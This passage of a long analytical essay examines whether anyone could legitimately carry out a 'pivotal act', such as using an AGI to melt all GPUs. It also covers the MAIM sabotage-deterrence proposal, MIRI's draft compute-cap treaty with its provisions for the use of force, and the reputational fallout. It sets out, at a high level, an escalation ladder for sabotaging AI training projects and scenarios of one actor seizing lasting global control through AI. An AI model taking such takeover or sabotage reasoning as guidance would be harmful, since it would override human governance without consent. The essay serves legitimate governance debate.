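Critch and Bensinger disagreed mainly about which plan was more likely to keep humanity alive. Even if they had settled that, they could still have disagreed about whether anyone was entitled to carry the plan out. If a lab tested its machines for years, melted every GPU in the world without injuring anyone, and prevented a catastrophe, it would not have been reckless. But it would still have destroyed other people's property and overruled every government on Earth without permission.

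Medical law also distinguishes recklessness from illegitimacy. If a competent adult refuses surgery, a surgeon who operates anyway commits a legal wrong, even if the operation saves the patient's life. A decision can also be legitimate but reckless, as when a parliament lawfully approves a dam that engineers have warned will collapse. Better engineering can answer the charge that an act is reckless, but not the charge that the people behind it had no right to decide.

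### Where a right to decide for others comes from

Political philosophers have usually traced legitimacy to four sources. One is consent. John Locke argued in 1689 that nobody can be subjected to another person's political power without agreeing to it, though David Hume objected in 1748 that hardly anyone had ever agreed to their government. Another is lawful authority, which comes from rules that people already recognise. Such rules allow a tax inspector to demand a shop's accounts but give a neighbour no such right, even if the neighbour would spend the money better.

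Accountability means that the people affected by a decision can demand an explanation, reverse the decision or remove whoever made it. Public justification, which John Rawls made central to his later work, requires reasons that people with different values could reasonably accept. A group doesn't meet that standard by saying that it did the calculation and that others would not have understood it.

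Joseph Raz's view of authority is more favorable to pivotal acts. He thought an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by deciding for themselves. Everyone has a reason not to die, so a lab might qualify, but only if it reliably knew how to prevent extinction and other people had some way to tell that it did.

### Five enforcers of the same limit

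Suppose that nobody may own more than a certain number of AI chips, and that an enforcer destroys any larger stock. Suppose also that the enforcer changes while the rule and the machines stay the same.

| Enforcer | Who has consented? | Where is it lawful? | Who can hold the enforcer to account? | Can it justify itself publicly first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A private lab | Its own staff, at most | Nowhere | Courts, if they can still reach it | Hardly, since the plan needs secrecy |
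| A lab backed by one small state | One government | In that state | That state's courts and voters | Hardly, for the same reason |
| A great power | One government | At home | Its own institutions, and rivals strong enough to resist | Yes, but rivals will doubt its motives |
| A coalition | Its members | In member states | The members, who can check one another | Yes, at least to its members |
| A near-universal treaty body | Nearly every government | Nearly everywhere | Member states, if the rules give them real power | Yes, through open negotiation |

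A small state that backs a lab can remove the objection that the lab's staff are criminals, at least under its own law. Yudkowsky's half-imagined pact between the head of DeepMind and Singapore would have done this. But Singapore has about 6 million people, less than 0.1% of humanity, and its parliament can't legalise the destruction of chips in Texas. State backing also makes one problem worse, because destroying those chips would then be an attack by one country on another and not just a crime by a company.

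A great power has inspectors, diplomats and lawyers, so it may well enforce the limit more carefully than a lab would. That would make enforcement less reckless, but a great power has less legitimacy than its size suggests. American voters could remove a president who misused the machines, but about 96% of the world's people have no vote in American elections. The United States is strong enough to make the ban last, but its strength doesn't give it the right to impose one.

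If a coalition included both the United States and China, it would be much harder to object that one was using safety as an excuse to dominate the other. Other countries would have a new complaint, that the two leaders had frozen the technology while they were ahead. India made a similar complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which it never signed. The treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members.

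A near-universal treaty body would meet most of these objections, but some remain. A treaty doesn't bind a state that hasn't joined it. The UN Security Council can impose duties on every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. Many governments that would sign don't represent their people, and people not yet born can't consent. The body can also be wrong. If it bans research that would have cured a disease, no country remains where scientists can show that the ban was a mistake.

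Consent and accountability generally improve as the decision moves from a private lab towards a treaty body, but action becomes slower. A lab could act within a day of deciding to, while a treaty might take decades. Defenders of pivotal acts therefore argue that the right to impose a limit matters less in an emergency, and don't usually claim that a lab has as strong a right as a treaty body.

### The argument from necessity

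The argument can be set out in five premises:

1. Unless somebody intervenes, someone will soon build an AGI that kills everyone.
2. A forcible shutdown would probably prevent this.
3. Nobody with a better claim to authority will act in time.
4. The shutdown would do far less harm than human extinction.
5. In an emergency, people may override the rights of others to prevent a far greater harm, if no gentler means will work.

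It follows that whoever can carry out the shutdown may do so. In a 2022 EA Forum discussion of *AGI Ruin*, one participant found the choice easy, reasoning that the damage to the species would be negligible if most people lost only their GPUs. Although normally a hardline libertarian, this participant was willing to go "full Orwellian" on this subject.

The moral principle in the fifth premise is widely accepted. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a locked cabin, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Most people think the hiker may do this but should pay the owner back. The owner still has rights even though the hiker may override them, so a lab that melted the world's GPUs would at least owe their owners an enormous sum.

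But the hiker doesn't acquire the cabin or the power to decide who may enter the mountains next winter. The philosopher A. John Simmons distinguished whether an institution does enough good to justify having it from whether it has a right to command particular people. Necessity can excuse a single act of destruction, but the GPU plan needs continuing enforcement. Even if all five premises are true and the lab may act during the emergency, that doesn't oblige anyone else to obey it afterwards.

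Defenders could reply that the lab is acting for the owners' benefit, since they would otherwise die too. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient without consent on similar grounds. But governments can answer, and a lab with time to design the machines also has time to ask them. If it doesn't ask because it expects a refusal, it is like a surgeon whose patient has refused. Yudkowsky did expect the owners of the labs and their governments to refuse.

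### Emergencies that the rescuer declares

The hiker can see the blizzard, and a court can check the weather records afterwards. With AGI, the group that wants to act would also decide whether there is an emergency, and if it succeeded, nobody could tell whether the shutdown had stopped an AGI from killing everyone or whether that would never have happened. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, by contrast, investigators could establish that the country did not have the stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons that the coalition had expected to find.

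The first three premises are therefore the vulnerable ones, because a sincere group can be certain of them and wrong. Suppose labs had 100 opportunities to shut down all their rivals, and extinction was imminent on five of those occasions. If labs recognise a real emergency 90% of the time and mistake an ordinary situation for an emergency 10% of the time, they would act correctly 4.5 times on average and needlessly 9.5 times. About two-thirds of the shutdowns would be mistakes, even though each lab is right 90% of the time.

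These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks real emergencies are common will get a much better ratio. A defender could also reasonably accept 9.5 needless shutdowns in exchange for saving humanity 4.5 times if each shutdown destroyed only hardware, but not if some of them started a nuclear war or left one group permanently in charge. The fourth premise is much easier to believe about melting the chips than about everything that would have to follow.

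Emergency powers often outlast their emergencies. Syria's state of emergency, for example, lasted from 1963 to 2011. The Roman Republic limited dictators to six months, and the consul who named a dictator normally chose someone else, so one official declared the emergency and another received the power. This arrangement worked for a long time before Sulla and then Caesar took the office without a real time limit. A lab with an overwhelming AGI would face weaker safeguards than Rome's, because it would declare the emergency itself, hold the power, and decide when to give it up.

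One participant in the 2022 discussion read Yudkowsky's plan as taking over the world and stopping anybody else from building AI, and called it "absolutely terrible" because it risked stable totalitarianism, a tyranny that never ends. The economist Bryan Caplan had argued in 2008 that totalitarian states tend to soften when a leader dies, but an AI running a world regime would not die of old age. Like Bostrom's bad singleton, the regime would also have no freer neighbours. The participant thought that if global domination was the only way to survive, humanity was already doomed, and preferred to work on the many scenarios in which Yudkowsky was wrong.

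Somebody answered that an AGI could enforce the limit without prisons, executions or fear. It would be so efficient that trying to build a rival would be like fighting gravity, they said, while people would remain free to use weaker AI against cancer and ageing. This would be a gentler regime than any human dictatorship, but nobody could do anything if the limit turned out to be in the wrong place or if those in charge began to add others.

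One weakness of the objection is that preferring the scenarios in which Yudkowsky is wrong, though sensible if they are likely, leaves open what to do if he is right. It is unclear whether permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction, and people who think that some human future is better than none will still see a pivotal act as the lesser evil.

### Soares on whose values the future gets

In October 2022, Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, responded to people who had asked him whether a small subset of humanity should have so much control over the future. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (Soares, 2022), he agreed that it would be better if a competent worldwide collaboration managed the arrival of AGI. Since none existed, he thought the job fell to whoever happened to be in a position to do it. He also doubted that committees would do it well.

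Soares nevertheless thought it morally imperative that such a group not directly decide how the future goes. He wanted it to remove the immediate danger and then pass the larger questions to a process that leaves room for moral growth. He pointed out that it would have been terrible if the ancient Romans had fixed their morals for all time, and he expected later generations to feel the same about ours. He also thought the group should make no lasting decisions while under time pressure.

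He was fairly optimistic that a successful group would behave this way. Anyone able to align an AGI and end the danger would have to be unusually competent and sane, and he thought such people would also tend to see why they shouldn't impose their own morals. All the serious alignment researchers he knew of were trying not to.

Technical skill and restraint may not go together so reliably. Many of the physicists who built the atomic bomb were thoughtful people, but they did not decide how to use it. A lab's researchers might intend to hand over power, but its owners, its government or a new chief executive might not. Soares's evidence also comes from people who didn't yet have the power, and it is easier to renounce power before acquiring it.

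A commenter criticized the essay on different grounds, arguing that no neutral procedure exists for letting values develop. Somebody has to choose whose views count, how to combine them and what counts as an improvement, and different choices can lead to different futures. The commenter didn't object to making such a choice but wanted Soares to admit that the chooser would influence the result. A defender replied that human brains are very similar, that people have already converged on questions such as whether slavery is wrong, and that the universe has enough resources for those who still disagree to mostly live in different ways.

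The defender may be right that most people would find the result tolerable. But Soares mainly answers the fear that one group will impose its values, and leaves open what gives that group the right to act. A group that stops everyone else's AI research is already imposing its view of the risk on people who disagree. Under his plan, those people would also have to trust a promise to hand back control that no court, voter or rival could enforce. Soares did support modest efforts at coordination between institutions, although he thought a single global project was unachievable.

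### Deterrence by sabotage

By 2025, some prominent proposals gave states the task of stopping dangerous AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a standoff they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If the rival kept control of the system, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone might die. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, and because each state expects this, none should try to build one.

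The sabotage would start with spying and could escalate to secretly degrading a training run, then to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally to bombing the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues thought bombing would probably be unnecessary. They proposed that states agree in advance on what each step means, keep large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a facility that only runs a chatbot.

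No treaty or court authorises these attacks. A state can expect an attack "if *any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", so the unilateralist's curse applies again, and one rival's mistake is enough to cause an attack. States have more to lose than a lab because the victim can retaliate. This makes them careful, but it doesn't make them accountable to the people affected, and countries without strong cyber forces get no say.

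Hendrycks and colleagues denied that they were advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities. They compared their work to Cold War analysis of nuclear deterrence, and contrasted it with earlier talk of an actor, possibly not a state, "melting all GPUs". The contrast is fair in one important respect, because a pivotal act leaves one actor able to disable everyone else, whereas under MAIM every great power stays vulnerable. A state that tried to perform a pivotal act would itself be a target. But they did more than describe deterrence, since they also urged states to expand their stock of cyberattacks against AI projects.

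*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising strategy but sees problems with it. Threats of sabotage can escalate into war, and they would probably slow AI progress without permanently halting it. If developers made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues could accept the point about a permanent halt, since they meant the standoff to lead eventually to slow, internationally supervised development. Their answer to the problem of hardened projects was that burying a huge data centre would take years and cost several hundred billion dollars, and that states should agree not to try.

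### MIRI's draft agreement

In a 2023 article in TIME, Yudkowsky called for states to enforce a worldwide halt. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a draft based partly on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. MIRI's own researchers later wrote a much more detailed text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a coalition led by the United States and China and open to every other country.

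The draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Smaller runs above 10^22 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it into a monitored facility. The draft would also ban research that makes AI more capable, and allow inspectors to interview researchers and monitor where they work.

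Article XII lets a member state use force to stop anyone, member or not, from developing superintelligence. A state with "credible evidence" could use cyberattacks to sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb its hardware. Force must be necessary and proportionate and, except in an emergency, must follow measures such as sanctions. The attacker must publicly state its targets and when it will stop, and may not annex territory or use the attack to replace a government.

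These rules meet several of the objections to a private lab. Members consent beforehand to being stopped by force if they break the limits. The public statement provides some justification, and an Executive Council reviews each attack, though only after it has happened. The Council begins with only the United States and China as members and acts by consensus, so either could apparently block a finding against itself.

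The legal basis for using force against a country that never joined is weaker. Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and argue that the speed of the threat may require states to act first. Many lawyers accept a strike to stop an imminent attack, but a training run is much further from an attack. Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. The draft cites later cases, including the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, but the fact that states do such things doesn't show that the law allows them.

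The draft's definitions make the problem worse because they presume that any unauthorised project over the limits aims at superintelligence. A non-member that trained a model of DeepSeek-V3's size for its hospitals could face an attack under rules it never accepted. A country that withdraws must give up its large chip clusters during a year's notice and could still be attacked afterwards. Scher and colleagues would answer that a superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone, so no country can have a right to opt out. This applies the argument from necessity to a state instead of a lab, and it still depends on whether the danger is as great as they believe.

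Hendrycks and colleagues had argued some months earlier that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armies want the dangerous capabilities, nobody could verify compliance, and states break treaties that aren't backed by force. MIRI's draft agreement provides for inspections and the use of force, so it answers the last two objections on paper. It doesn't explain how to reduce armies' desire for these capabilities, and Scher and colleagues acknowledged that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist.

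They also responded to the charge of authoritarianism. They admitted that governments could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but considered the present course more dangerous because a private company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. This comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is coming soon, but otherwise the world would be accepting surveillance without avoiding anything worse.

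Ordinary members would have little power to correct such a mistake. They could recommend amendments, but the Council could ignore them, and its own amendments would bind everyone as soon as all Council members agreed. Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to last until the danger had passed, possibly for decades, and suggested conditions for lifting it, such as years of success in alignment research. But because every Council member must support a change, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place after the rest of the world had decided it was safe to end.

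## What evidence there is of reputational harm

The 2022 dispute could have damaged AI governance work only if a government minister or adviser heard of the GPU example and trusted other people in the field less because of it. Those people could include a researcher who only wants to discuss reporting rules.

Harm like this leaves few traces, because officials who decline a meeting seldom explain why. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that the example did real damage, and expects such damage to leave a public trace 30% of the time. If they searched everywhere and found nothing, they should still think damage about 41% likely (0.35/0.85). Silence from officials would therefore be only weak evidence against the claim. An insider's worry about how outsiders will react is weak evidence for it, because it is a prediction of their reaction rather than a report of it.

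### Complaints from inside the community

In the 2022 EA Forum discussion of *AGI Ruin*, one participant wrote that Yudkowsky's repeated suggestion of using an AGI to burn all GPUs made the AI safety community seem "thoroughly supervillain-y" and encouraged racing. The participant also feared that somebody might actually try it with a system that was neither aligned nor powerful enough to do it without catastrophic damage.

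In this comment, the participant named the GPU example and said it made the whole community look bad. But the participant didn't mention any outsider who had reacted that way and was guessing at the impression, much as Critch had when he warned that jokes about melting chip factories would frighten people.

Another participant thought effective altruists and rationalists had avoided the subject for years, partly because pivotal acts sound weird and scary to anyone who wants to seem respectable. If so, worry about reputation was already doing some harm by keeping researchers away from a question they needed to answer. Others gave different reasons for the silence. One had kept quiet for fear of giving bad actors ideas, and had assumed that people better at mathematics and alignment were working on the problem privately. Another said many researchers expected AI to advance gradually and so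 saw no need for a single sudden act.

In June 2023, an EA Forum member wrote about a worry that people see longtermists as power-seeking. Longtermists believe that improving the long-term future is a moral priority, and many of them work on AI risk. The member thought that when longtermists say "we should try and influence the long-term future", they mean everyone, but their listeners take "we" to mean the longtermists. To those listeners, it sounds as if a small group, many of them wealthy and well-educated white men, intends to take charge of something that nobody had thought anyone could control.

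One commenter replied that this wasn't entirely a misreading. The commenter said the "pivotal act" material from "certain people in the Bay" (the San Francisco Bay Area) sounded like an attempt to seize control of the future temporarily "without worrying too much about actual consent", and compared it to Lenin's belief that the state would wither away once the dictatorship of the proletariat had achieved its aims. The post's author answered that he didn't know the material and was unsure how it related to longtermism, but agreed that it would be an example of power-seeking.

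The author cared enough about longtermism's reputation to write about it and had held back the draft for a few months, yet he still hadn't come across pivotal acts. He is only one person, but the dispute may have been much less well known than its participants supposed, even among EA Forum users. The commenter then gave him the first Google result for "Yudkowsky pivotal act", Critch's April 2022 post. An official who searched for the term at the time might well have found the criticism before the argument it criticised.

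The commenter also had the impression that Bostrom favoured a single world government in control of everything important. Somebody else thought Bostrom cared less about perfecting the world than about preventing catastrophes that separate states can't prevent. The commenter accepted this but thought the view was no less dangerous, because people who would laugh at extreme measures for a utopian goal might accept them if the alternative was everyone dying.

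A second participant mentioned "hints" that MIRI planned to build a partly aligned AGI and use it to take over the world, but said they did not know how much truth there was in this. Others instead blamed the perception of power-seeking on Sam Bankman-Fried's attempt to get candidates elected to Congress, lavish buildings for longtermist events, and quantitative arguments so abstract that outsiders suspect a trick.

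The closest thing to data came from someone who had read applications for a fellowship for British teenagers. Applicants had to give their strongest objection to a video about improving the distant future or to a talk by William MacAskill, the philosopher best known for promoting longtermism. The reader couldn't remember the worry about power coming up much, if at all, in 334 answers. Quite a lot of applicants objected to prioritising future people while others are suffering today. Applicants were told to focus on the core argument, which may have discouraged remarks about the people making it, but the post's author still counted the result as some evidence against his worry. The answers are weak evidence of how officials would react, or of how the teenagers would have reacted to a plan to melt GPUs.

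### Ngo on power-seeking and backlash

Yudkowsky brought up melting GPUs in a 2021 conversation with Ngo, so Ngo was unusually well placed to blame the example for any later hostility. In 2024, while working at OpenAI but writing in a personal capacity, he gave a much broader explanation. He argued that the AI safety community was "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, prefers to hire people who share its concerns, and tries to shape the values of AI systems.

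In his view, the world has strong defences against anyone who appears to be gathering power, and they often work regardless of the person's stated reasons. He gave five examples of backlash:

- public criticism of labs for not releasing their models
- criticism of funding by a few billionaires
- conspiratorial journalism about AI safety
- complaints from AI ethicists about whose values an AI would follow
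- a movement for faster AI progress and open-source models

None of these is a reaction to the GPU example. Ngo didn't mention pivotal acts either, but his closing advice is closely related. He warned against believing that your job is to "ensure" that things go well or to find a "sufficient" plan, because other people might be unreasonable enough to spoil the plan, and you will then want to control them. Someone who argues that a single reckless lab is enough to end the world, and that somebody must therefore stop all such labs, is reasoning this way.

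Some readers objected that Ngo's term covered too much. One gave the example of Alice, who goes to networking events to look for a job in housing policy. The reader argued that nobody would call this power-seeking or feel threatened by it, and thought the problem lay in particular tactics that people find offensive. Ngo replied that going to one event is harmless, but that Alice looks different if she takes every opportunity to pitch herself to the most powerful people she can find. He was describing that pattern, and he doubted that a movement could avoid the backlash through cleverer tactics.

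If the reader is right, researchers could have avoided much of the damage from the GPU example by not saying alarming things. Ngo's view implies that they would have met a good deal of hostility anyway, just for raising money and placing people in government.

Another reader thought AI safety advocates would need something close to having their own people in power, though under constraints, because nothing gentler would work. Ngo answered that people who expect doom tend to overrate such strategies. A third reader wanted a more rigorous comparison with movements such as climate activism, which I think is the most useful objection.

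Climate campaigners raise money, lobby and place staff in government too, and they also meet hostility. Nobody can tell whether AI safety advocates provoke an unusual amount of hostility without comparing them with groups like this.

### How listeners turn a hypothetical into a proposal

Ngo had described a narrower problem a year earlier, in *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* (2023). He borrowed a distinction between decoupling and contextualising norms in conversation. Under decoupling norms, people judge a claim by itself, and it seems sloppy to complain about what it might imply. Under contextualising norms, speakers look careless or evasive if they don't address the likely implications. LessWrong follows decoupling norms very strongly, while policy discussions tend to follow contextualising ones.

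Someone who says that outcome X is worse than outcome Y can seem to be recommending Y as a way to avoid X. Suppose a philosopher says that a child's accidental death is worse than the murder of an old person, all else being equal. Other philosophers won't hear this as a recommendation to murder the old to save children, but listeners in a policy discussion may take it as partial support for doing so unless the speaker adds the right caveats.

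Ngo didn't apply this to the GPU example, but it fits well. A LessWrong reader can discuss how much power it would take to melt every GPU without asking whether anyone should. An official would want to know why Yudkowsky chose that example and what he wanted people to do. Since he clearly thought extinction was worse than losing every GPU, a listener who follows contextualising norms would think he was recommending that someone melt them.

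A speaker can block this inference by explaining why the ranking doesn't justify the action. Ngo's example was a war that would prevent something worse. Someone might still refuse to start it because they have a rule against starting wars, because endorsing one war makes others more likely, or because people gave them the power to start it trusting that they wouldn't. Yudkowsky had disowned the GPU plan mainly on technical grounds, but Ngo's account suggests an official would need a different kind of reassurance.

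Ngo thought contextualising norms exist partly for good reasons, because they make it harder for people to steer a conversation with hypotheticals that put the burden of proof on an opponent and then claim to be "just asking questions". He had made a similar complaint about the pivotal act framing in 2021.

He also distinguished lawful from unlawful force. People can advocate widely supported military interventions abroad without breaking a taboo, but advocating violence by individuals breaks a strong one, which he urged others to respect. By this reasoning, an official should be more tolerant of governments that bomb a data centre under an international agreement than of a company that melts everybody's chips. The public soon had a chance to react to the idea of governments bombing data centres.

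### The TIME article and the press

On 29 March 2023, TIME published Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He called for a worldwide shutdown of large GPU clusters and training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would track every GPU sold and cap computing power, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, he wanted others to be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

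In this proposal, unlike in the GPU example, states would do the destroying, openly and under an agreement, and no AGI would be involved. Yudkowsky also meant it as a real proposal, so he couldn't say it was only an illustration.

Yudkowsky's readers disagreed about how far the agreement covered the strikes. In the EA Forum discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one participant described the proposal as international treaties "with teeth" and warned that it didn't excuse other ideas that merely sounded as extreme. Another replied that Yudkowsky went considerably further, since he would attack countries that had never signed. The second reading is closer to what Yudkowsky wrote, because he referred to a country "outside the agreement". A strike on that country would be an attack under rules it hadn't accepted, so the proposal would have part of the same problem as melting GPUs.

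The press focused on the violence. Futurism reported Yudkowsky's view that there should be "hell to pay" for anyone who broke the limits. Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, came from another passage, in which Yudkowsky wanted diplomats to treat preventing extinction by AI as a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange. He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

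Vice's headline leaves out that Yudkowsky was comparing nuclear war with extinction. But he believed that building advanced AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, so to him building it was nearly the same as extinction. Vice's substantive criticism was that he asked people to fear a hypothetical catastrophe more than the likelihood that the measures he proposed would start a nuclear war.

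In the comments on *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms*, readers argued about who was to blame for the reaction. One commenter thought that most people can't reliably keep track of two claims and the relation between them, so if somebody says that X would imply Y, they hear both X and Y. In this commenter's view, readers who didn't already know how deterrence works had therefore replaced Yudkowsky's sentence with something simpler and crazier. The commenter thought a short lecture on international relations would have helped the article, but that simplifying everything in this way would be catastrophic, because nobody could then discuss alignment properly.

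Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky could easily have fixed the passage, since most smart people looking for dangerous sentences would have picked out the ones about nuclear war within five minutes. The same commenter called "run some risk" needlessly vague, and said researchers could do the difficult thinking where readers follow the details and use simpler language in public. A third suspected that the hostility came from disagreement about how much danger was acceptable in order to slow AI down, and had little to do with conversational norms.

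A later review supports the third explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares made a similar proposal in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, reported that under the proposal an international coalition would destroy rogue data centres by "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", even at the risk of nuclear war. The reviewer understood the proposal and still rejected the argument for it, so clearer writing wouldn't have won over this reviewer, though it might have prevented Vice's headline.

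The reaction to the TIME article also suggests that the GPU example could have done serious damage if it had reached the same audience, though it doesn't show that the example did any. By Ngo's account, airstrikes by governments should be easier to defend than the GPU example, and they still caused a scandal.

### Critics of longtermism and of AI regulation

Émile Torres, a prominent critic of longtermism, published *Selling "longtermism"* (Torres, 2022) in Salon on 10 September, about three months after *AGI Ruin* and two months before Bankman-Fried's company collapsed. This timing makes the article a useful comparison. Torres accused longtermists of infiltrating governments, courting billionaires and hiding their stranger beliefs behind careful marketing, and cited $46.1 billion in committed funding and efforts to "strategically channel EAs into the U.S. government".

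Torres had searched the EA Forum for embarrassing material and quoted much of it, including members' worries about how they looked to outsiders. The main charges were about money, marketing and political influence, and Torres could make them without mentioning GPUs. Torres also quoted the philosopher Peter Singer's concern that a focus on existential risk could justify "almost anything" that improves humanity's odds of surviving. A plan to melt the world's GPUs would have illustrated this concern vividly, but Singer's objection applies to longtermist reasoning in general.

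Opponents of AI regulation had different complaints. *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023) was written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. According to the institute's key points from the study, a worldwide AI regulator would be "both unwise and unlikely to work", because many countries would refuse to sign up and no major power would restrict itself while its adversaries advanced. Yudkowsky had been just as pessimistic about governments in 2021, and used that pessimism to argue for a pivotal act. Thierer preferred continuous communication and cooperation between countries, developers and professional bodies, which is closer to Critch's many institutions. His practical objection to a global regulator would be equally strong if nobody had ever proposed a pivotal act.

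Other critics targeted the rhetoric itself. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, set out to document extreme statements about AI, and called 2023 and 2024 "banner years" for panics about it. The TIME article appeared in that period, which followed the release of ChatGPT. The dispute over pivotal acts came earlier, when far fewer people outside the field were paying attention.

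### What reached officials

The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records a reporter asking about Yudkowsky's article the day after TIME published it. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identifies the reporter as the network's correspondent Peter Doocy. He first asked about an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Jean-Pierre answered that the administration had already published a blueprint for an AI bill of rights and was working on a wider approach to AI risks.

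Doocy then said that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expected that "literally everyone on Earth will die" without an indefinite pause. He asked whether Jean-Pierre agreed that this did not sound good. She and others in the room laughed, and she remarked on his delivery. He said it sounded crazy and asked whether it was. She repeated that there was a comprehensive process, and later thanked him "for the drama". The next reporter returned to an American journalist detained in Russia, apologising for raising "a little more serious topic".

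This is good evidence that Yudkowsky's fear of extinction reached the White House and that people there found it funny. It isn't evidence about the GPU example, which nobody mentioned, and Doocy didn't bring up the airstrikes either. The laughter may have been as much about Doocy's delivery as about the claim. A report in The Independent, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means...* (Asher, 2023), put the laughter in its headline, so readers who had never heard of MIRI learned that people at the White House had laughed at the idea.

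Being laughed at does not necessarily mean losing influence. Jean-Pierre also said that the administration was taking AI "very seriously", and seven months later President Biden signed his order on AI safety. Fox News asked the National Security Council about the proposed moratorium and had received no comment after more than 24 hours. Its report also quoted senators from both parties who wanted more oversight of AI, including Gary Peters, who was planning a series of hearings.

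Two senators treated warnings of human extinction from AI differently at a hearing on 16 May 2023. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use AI to kill everybody, intentionally or not. He named nobody, so the remark can't be traced to Yudkowsky or to pivotal acts. Senator Richard Blumenthal wasn't put off by the talk of extinction. He read out an old statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of a more familiar worry, the effect on jobs.

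In September 2025, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, one of the best-known foreign policy think tanks in Washington, released a podcast interview with MIRI's Soares (Bateman and Soares, 2025). Carnegie introduced him as one of the world's leading AI "doomers" and called his argument provocative, but it also gave him time to explain how the United States, China and other countries could stop superintelligence together. By then he had a bestselling book, and AI had become a much bigger political subject. The interview is evidence against MIRI's lasting exclusion, but it can't show whether less famous researchers lost meetings in 2022 or 2023.

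### FTX and the funding of policy staff

FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. He had been a major funder of effective altruist causes, including AI safety, and one of the largest donors in the 2022 American elections. Politicians therefore knew him as a donor, and some had questioned him when he testified to Congress about cryptocurrency. A House committee held a hearing on the collapse in December 2022.

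An official who distrusted Bankman-Fried could easily have come to distrust the researchers he had funded. Insiders worried about this, and one reader of Ngo's 2024 argument wanted the community to choose its role models and spokespeople carefully to "avoid another SBF". But a hearing about missing customer money isn't evidence that legislators thought any less of advice about AI, so the damage to AI governance work is an inference here too.

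Criticism of policy staff was more directly connected to AI governance work. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, one of the main funders of AI safety, was helping to pay for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that these fellows would draw attention from present harms to distant catastrophes, and that the resulting rules might favour the leading AI companies. Two months later, Politico reported that large technology companies were also helping to fund congressional fellows who worked on AI.

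The people in these reports were already advising legislators, so an office that read the reports had a practical reason to question the advice. The reports also fit Ngo's broader explanation, since they concern ordinary fundraising and job placement. Reports like these could lead a legislator to distrust even a researcher who had never heard of a pivotal act.

The timing makes it very hard to separate these causes. Only about five months passed between *AGI Ruin* and the collapse of FTX, and few officials were thinking about AGI during that time. ChatGPT came out at the end of the month in which FTX collapsed, and the TIME article followed four months later. An official who first took an interest in AI in 2023 would have done so after all of these events, and might not have known which of them had shaped the field's reputation.

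The TIME article is the statement about AI best documented as having reached policymakers, because an official transcript records a reporter quoting it to the President's spokeswoman. FTX reached Congress as a financial scandal, and the criticism of donor-funded fellows concerned people who already worked in Congress. The clearest complaints about the GPU example come from the EA Forum, and none of the people who made them described an official who had heard of it. The evidence shows that some of these causes reached officials, but not which did the most damage.

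## Whether governance writing dropped the language of singletons

If the dispute embarrassed researchers who write for officials, it may have changed their vocabulary. To avoid reminding readers of melting GPUs, they could have stopped writing "pivotal act", and might also have dropped "singleton" and "decisive strategic advantage", the older terms for one actor's dominance. Showing that they dropped these terms requires first checking whether they used them before 2022.

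### A research agenda and a proposal for regulation

Bostrom's vocabulary should be easiest to find at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began inside his institute at Oxford. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe, the political scientist who led the centre, traced its origins to the institute's work on superintelligence, most notably Bostrom's book. GovAI had a core team of five full-time researchers in 2018.

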